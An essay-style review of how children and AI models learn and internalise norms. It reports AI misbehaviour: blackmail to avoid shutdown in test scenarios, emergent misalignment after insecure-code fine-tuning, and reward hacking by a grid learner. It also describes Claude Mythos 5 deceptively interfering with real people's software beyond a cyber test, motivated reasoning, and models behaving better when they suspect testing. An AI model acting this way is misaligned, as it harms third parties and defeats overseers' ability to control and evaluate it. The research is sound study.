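| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% | 90% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1% | 1% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 91% | 89% | 100% |

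The strongest models succeeded far more often than the small ones, which suggests that scale matters. Part of the difference is general ability, since the small models often failed to reach the counter or the door at all. But general ability doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 44% of the time. It succeeded 91% of the time when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was.

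GPT-5.6 Sol also copied less than the models in the debate. The researchers took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave every other character an extra habit that nobody enforced. It kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. This is encouraging, but the test used only norms it already handled perfectly, and a red cross at the moment of the offence is far more informative than "No response."

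The human score of 88% counts only the best result on each of 25 norms, from fifty participants who tried two norms each. It shows that the tasks are possible, but not that an ordinary person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models' stated guesses improved most after the models broke a norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all when others complied. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

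In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol settled on the false rule that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. It kept this rule for 56 steps, while other characters broke it 173 times without a penalty, and dropped it only after receiving a penalty that the rule did not explain. By contrast, three-year-olds in Butler and colleagues' experiment had mostly stopped defending a rule after a few puppets had broken it.

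The design may exaggerate the difference. The model's prompt kept a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so evidence from compliant behaviour soon disappeared. This can't be the whole explanation, because 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, which would have left some 30 counterexamples in the prompt at any time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach a small model normative competence. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, much as McCoy and Griffiths had trained a network on artificial languages before English. Before training, the model never succeeded on the test norms. The best training, which combined choosing permitted actions with judging other characters' actions, raised its success rate to 14%, but its guesses still hardly changed when it watched others. Training one small model on 33 norms is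 a weak test of the general approach, but it does show that a small amount of training isn't enough.

The two experiments fit the idea that pretraining supplies a prior. Models do well on norms that people write about and much worse when they must infer an unfamiliar rule from people's reactions. Stronger models narrow this gap without closing it, and neither experiment can show how far additional scale would narrow it.

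### Bad code and bad character

If pretraining gives models a prior about values, that prior should affect what they learn from examples that fit several values. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this by accident in 2025, in work that *Conditional misalignment* (2026) summarises. They fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws when users asked for programming help. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

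Others have found the same effect with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The effect can also appear without further training, when the harmful examples are only in the prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that it matters whether the prompt presents harmful answers as material to read or as a pattern for the model to continue.

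At least two rules fit the examples of flawed code: "write insecure code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms its users". The size principle does not favour the narrow rule here, even after thousands of examples that all concern code, because in ordinary fine-tuning the model learns which answer to give to each question, not why the researchers chose those questions. Both rules predict flawed answers to programming questions equally well. Like violators picked from a Glerk village, the examples give no evidence of how far the rule extends, so the choice between the rules depends only on the learner's prior.

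The models' behaviour suggests a prior that bad conduct tends to come from bad character. That prior is reasonable if they learned it from text, because a person who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways. The children in the Boston study seemed to reason similarly about Neighborhood X.

Pretraining isn't the only possible source of the bias. A broad change in a network might be easier for the training procedure to make than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the model's state before the narrow training matters. A model's internal activity on the test questions before that training partly predicted how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Other parts of the evidence were weaker, and broad misalignment varied considerably from question to question.

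Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing in harmless examples, by training on harmless examples afterwards, or by adding an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in context, such as one saying that cheating is allowed on a particular coding task. *Conditional misalignment* found that models treated in these ways can look safe on ordinary tests but still misbehave when a test contains cues from the original training. The extra training may have taught them when to behave badly instead of teaching them not to. A strong prior can therefore help a model learn either the right values or the wrong ones quickly, and a good score on familiar tests doesn't show which it has learned.

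### Training on reasons

When examples leave the underlying value open, developers can state and explain it. As with the rule against litter, a learner who knows what a rule is for can extend it to cases the examples don't cover. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It had previously used a list of separate principles. The new document keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases and explains why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to put safety first when aims conflict, meaning that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

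*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such training at Anthropic. The tests were fictional scenarios in which an AI system can get what it wants by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced this rate only to 15%. Training on conversations in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

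The researchers then used conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These looked much less like the test, but they worked equally well with only three million tokens, about 28 times fewer than before. The model had therefore probably not just memorised how to behave in the test scenarios.

But the answers with better reasons were also better in other ways. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution as closely as possible, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19% rather than about 1%. The experiments show that well-considered answers teach more than bare refusals, but they don't isolate how much of the improvement comes from stating reasons.

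### Changing the prior directly

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude fell back on its pretraining prior in situations that its safety training hadn't covered. Many stories about AI systems end badly, so a model that treats a scenario as a story may give it a bad ending. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

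They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which is still high. This is direct evidence that changing a model's training text changes how it acts in situations the new text doesn't mention.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set attributed a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, to valuing affordability, and the other attributed it to a liking for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views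 on politics and culture.

Since the examples were the same, only the documents can explain the difference. Ayars and Nichols had used similar logic to change people's priors. In the cheese experiment, the researchers went further in one respect by supplying the explanations in advance, which let them choose what the examples would mean.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. In scenarios where an AI system learns that a company may replace it, documents followed by example conversations cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Example conversations that included the model's reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with enough of these conversations, Qwen3 32B did about equally well without the documents. Explanations seem to reduce the number of examples needed here, as a good prior should, but they may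 not be necessary.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. They started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or detailed sub-rules, keeping the total length the same. Both versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 32B twisted rules this way in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. Qwen3 32B showed the same order, but the rates were so low that the differences were small. The evidence favours giving reasons, though detailed rules are still useful.

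Most of this evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and much of it concerns a few kinds of fictional scenario. In other simulated workplaces, Anthropic has since found frontier models altering records and hiding changes to code.

The documents in one of the Qwen experiments totaled 41 million tokens, about a millionth of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3. This small addition could have such a large effect only because the model could already understand, from pretraining, an argument about why a rule exists. But the extra documents determined which values the model learned from its examples, and people had decided what the model should learn from those documents.

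## Knowing a norm and being motivated to follow it

GPT-4.5 estimated Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour more accurately than any of the Americans who gave them. This shows that the model can infer norms, but inferring a norm doesn't create the motivation to follow it. Nativists think children inherit that motivation along with the mechanisms for learning norms, while Heyes thinks it develops from ordinary reward.

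### People who know the rules and break them

The usual example of knowing norms without being motivated to follow them is psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, a lack of guilt and persistent disregard for rules. Many people with psychopathic traits can say what their society forbids, and some do those things anyway. According to the popular view, they have learned the norms as well as anyone else but don't care about them.

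The evidence only partly supports the idea that psychopaths know moral norms but aren't motivated to follow them. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair interviewed psychopathic and other patients in British high-security hospitals about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it but that talking would then be fine. The psychopathic patients tended to say that both would still be wrong, and they mentioned the victim's suffering less often. They may not have understood the difference, or they may have condemned everything because they were locked up and wanted to show that they had learned the rules.

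In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked prisoners to sort acts by whether they would be wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners how many of the acts most people considered wrong in this sense, so condemning everything no longer made a prisoner look good. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others, although some component traits were associated with poorer sorting. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only a weak relationship between psychopathic traits and moral judgement.

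Heyes nevertheless describes psychopathy as a disorder that interferes with moral judgement, and cites evidence that psychopaths are worse at some kinds of learning unrelated to morality. So their knowledge of norms may also be slightly impaired. But the relationship between psychopathy and moral judgement seems too weak to explain how differently some psychopaths behave, which suggests that much of the difference is in motivation.

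Some philosophers would object that a person who feels no reluctance to hit somebody doesn't judge hitting to be wrong, and only knows that other people call it wrong. The objection affects how we should describe psychopaths, but it makes little practical difference for AI. A system that can predict what people call wrong passes every test of norm knowledge described so far, whether or not its predictions count as moral judgements.

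### Children when nobody is watching

A child who follows a rule in front of an adult may care about the rule itself or only about the adult's reaction. The obvious test is whether the child still follows the rule when alone.

In a 1995 study, Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan had mothers tell their two- and three-year-olds not to touch some attractive toys. Some children complied wholeheartedly, while others complied only as long as their mothers kept reminding them. The wholehearted ones were more likely to leave the toys alone after their mothers left the room. Two children can therefore behave equally well under supervision but differently once it ends. The study doesn't show what made some children wholehearted, and a calm temperament could explain both their wholehearted compliance and their restraint when alone.

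Older children still behave better when they are watched. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello found in 2012 that five-year-olds shared more stickers and stole fewer when another child was watching than when they were alone. The children evidently knew what others would think of stealing, but some of them acted on that knowledge only when somebody could see them.

Costly punishment might seem better evidence of motivation, because the punisher gives something up for no obvious gain. Heyes cites experiments in which children punished unfair sharing between two other people at their own expense from the age of six. House and colleagues found reliable punishment of selfishness across several societies only in children a few years older. Adults in the laboratory will even pay to punish someone who will never find out. Such punishment can't be meant to teach the offender a lesson, so these adults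 seem to want retribution for its own sake.

According to Heyes, experiments in everyday settings show that when no one is watching, Western adults rarely make a sacrifice to punish one stranger for wronging another. Ethnographers report that people in small-scale societies also rarely make sacrifices to punish an offender who hasn't seriously harmed them or their relatives. In an economic game, by contrast, the experimenter always sees what participants do, even when the other players don't, so some participants may punish to please or impress the experimenter.

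People may rarely punish others in everyday life even though they have the motive, since confronting a stranger in the street is much riskier than giving up a token in an experiment. A person might badly want to see a queue-jumper punished and still keep quiet. But the laboratory results can't show how strong the motive is, and studies of children have the further problem that the person watching is usually an adult.

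### Approval that outlasts the caregiver

If children first follow norms for approval, something else must motivate them when nobody is there to approve. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a computer model of how this could work. The learner is a reinforcement learning program that moves around a grid of 25 squares, avoiding obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches a green square. The positions of the green square, the obstacles and the learner keep changing, so it can't just memorise one route.

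Only the caregiver's approval makes the green square worth reaching. With the caregiver there, a walk of four steps earns about 0.22 points (0.4 − 4 × 0.045). Without the caregiver, the same walk loses 0.18 points, so the learner does better by never stepping forward. When the caregiver was removed after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore gave the learner a second neural network, which they call an internal social reward model. It works as follows:

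1. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores each social reward together with the situation and action that led to it.
2. The second network trains on these records until it can predict how much approval an action would earn.
3. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions take the place of the missing approval.
4. The learner goes on adjusting its behaviour, now to earn this internal reward.

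In symbols, the learner tries to maximise

U = R<sub>e</sub> + P × R<sub>s</sub> + (1 − P) × R<sub>i</sub>

where R<sub>e</sub> is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of walking), R<sub>s</sub> is the caregiver's approval and R<sub>i</sub> is the internal reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise.

With the second network, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training on grids with one obstacle, it also practised alone on grids with five, and did better there than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its score was not reliably different from that of a learner that still received real approval, but with only ten runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

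The internal reward carries over to new situations because the second network, which produces it, has a simpler task than the rest of the learner. To reach the square, the learner must plan a sequence of moves, and a new obstacle can ruin the plan. The second network only has to recognise that arriving at the square is good, which stays true however many obstacles there are.

The same method worked for helping. In another version, a boulder blocked a second character's way to the square, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that character arrived. After the caregiver left, a learner with the internal reward kept moving boulders out of the way in new grids, while one without it stopped helping.

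### When the learner internalises the wrong thing

The researchers also trained the second network on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, this learner earned more and more internal reward but reached the green square less and less often. In one example it walked in circles because the network wrongly rewarded some of the moves along the way. Researchers call this reward hacking. The learner was strongly motivated, but its internal reward poorly matched what the caregiver had wanted.

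Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the network's prediction error to roughly a tenth. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this could help explain when a child is ready for independence. That point would come when the benefit of a little more feedback no longer outweighs the burden of a longer upbringing on the caregiver and child.

More data would not fix every mistake. A parent watching a child help will probably praise the child for moving the boulder, before the other character reaches the square. The model would then learn that moving boulders is good in itself, and might keep moving them when nobody needed to get past. To avoid this, it would have to work out why the parent was pleased, much as an infant works out what an adult is trying to do. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their model cannot do this.

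The model also has its most important motivation built in. The formula adds the caregiver's approval directly to the learner's reward, so approval motivates the learner from its first move. Heyes likewise thinks that people inherit a strong response to social rewards, and the simulations show that such a response, combined with general learning, can produce behaviour that lasts without supervision. They don't show that children learn this way, since the researchers compared the learner only with other programs. The learner also has no concept of a norm, so it would internalise one caregiver's fondness for green squares as readily as a rule that everybody shares.

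Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their model with learning from human feedback, where people who rate a chatbot's answers act somewhat like caregivers, and the network that learns to predict their ratings resembles the internal reward model. But developers usually release the chatbot without that network, and the chatbot's own connections stay fixed while people use it. The released chatbot is more like the copy that stopped learning when the caregiver left. It won't unlearn its good behaviour for lack of approval, but it also has no separate internal reward to learn from in situations its training didn't cover.

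### Why upbringing works at all

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that people who want AI systems to share human goals should look at how caregivers raise children. In online discussions, AI alignment researchers have disagreed about whether an AI system could have anything like a childhood. The central question in that disagreement is why human childhoods usually produce adults with acceptable values.

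Some people think children become motivated to follow norms because adults understand children's inductive biases. Suppose a boy scowls as he agrees to tidy his room. His father can guess that a treat will get the room tidied today, but that the boy won't tidy it next year when there are no treats. The father can predict how his son will generalise from a reward without running the experiment or looking inside the boy's head. If developers understood neural networks this well, they could choose rewards for the habits they would lead to and worry less about whether each reward was perfect.

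Others reply that parents mostly succeed without understanding any of this. Parents pass on half their genes and raise their children in surroundings like the ones they grew up in. Children also copy adults who aren't paying attention to them. Deliberate effort has some effect, and parents determined to raise a pianist would probably succeed more often than other parents, but children pick up most values without their parents planning it. Defenders of the first view concede that deliberate parenting may not be the main factor, but say developers have an advantage over parents because they can choose a network's rewards as well as its experiences.

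On a third view, the reward function, which determines what a learner finds rewarding, matters more than inductive biases. A girl whose parents condemn stealing but whose friends steal and boast about it may well steal and hide it from her parents. She knows what both groups expect, and follows the one whose admiration she wants. An AI system that wanted to follow the customs of London, whatever those turned out to be, could learn them in many ways. The difficult part would be giving it that desire. A critic of this view answers that an AI system with that desire would already have acquired the most important human value, so value learning would be largely solved before the system learned any customs.

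Part of this dispute is about words, since a child's concern for approval is an inductive bias in the broad sense. But the simulations of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner bear on the rest. If the formula had given approval no weight, no amount of it would have brought the learner to the green square, which supports those who stress the reward function. For the undertrained learner, the formula did give weight to approval, but the learner still moved in circles because it generalised badly from the approval it had received. Getting the reward right is therefore necessary but not sufficient, at least in this small world.

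The view that genes mostly explain why children follow norms is the least encouraging for AI, which inherits no genes. But none of the experiments with children in this dispute test that view. A language model also starts with a great deal of exposure to what people write and say about right and wrong, which many parents and children share.

### A model that called its own conduct harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, was measuring how well several models could solve cybersecurity challenges. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the challenge and used deception to try to interfere with software run by real people unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions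 affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Internet access was on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. AISI said these conditions don't reflect the model's commercial use, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. Mythos 5 is in use only by organisations that Anthropic has invited.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the model had failed to realise that it would harm somebody. During long tasks, a model writes summaries of its work so far and continues from them. The researchers took the summary from just before the worst conduct and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and not part of the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or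 asked it directly about the person and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 described continuing as harmful and out of bounds more than half the time. But when carrying out the task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often acted in ways that they called harmful when asked. The size of this gap between action and judgment depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

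This looks like a case of knowing a norm without being motivated to follow it, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the model may not have applied what it knew while working on the task, just as a person absorbed in work can overlook something they would recognise at once if asked. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs where models went ahead, depending on the model.

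Mythos 5 also often reasoned that the person was simulated. Had that been true, the norm might not have applied, much as a norm against hitting doesn't apply in a boxing ring. But its reasons were poor. For example, it took signs that the person used AI tools as evidence that the person was an AI. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning, and all those they observed supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks causes it, though they lacked the training information needed to check.

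Motivation may also affect what a learner believes about the facts. A model might know a norm perfectly, be inclined to follow it, and still break it because another motive leads it to believe the present case is an exception. Better knowledge of norms would do little to prevent this.

### Newer models and the problem of being watched

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common such conduct is. The table shows how often each model attempted the most serious step and, for runs where it didn't, the main reason found in its reasoning.

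| Model | Attempted the most serious step | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
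| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

Anthropic's models since Mythos 5 did much better, while the rate rose from one OpenAI model to the next. GPT-5.5 never attempted the most serious step, but mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might behave worse where the same conduct is easier.

The improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret because the newer models may be more motivated to follow the norm, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. A child's good behaviour in front of an adult is ambiguous in the same way. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer models considered this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally refrain from misbehaving.

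In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have gone ahead because it believed nobody real was involved. Doing so still broke its instructions. To find out what either company's newest models do when they think the people are real and nobody is testing them, researchers would need simulations that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work.
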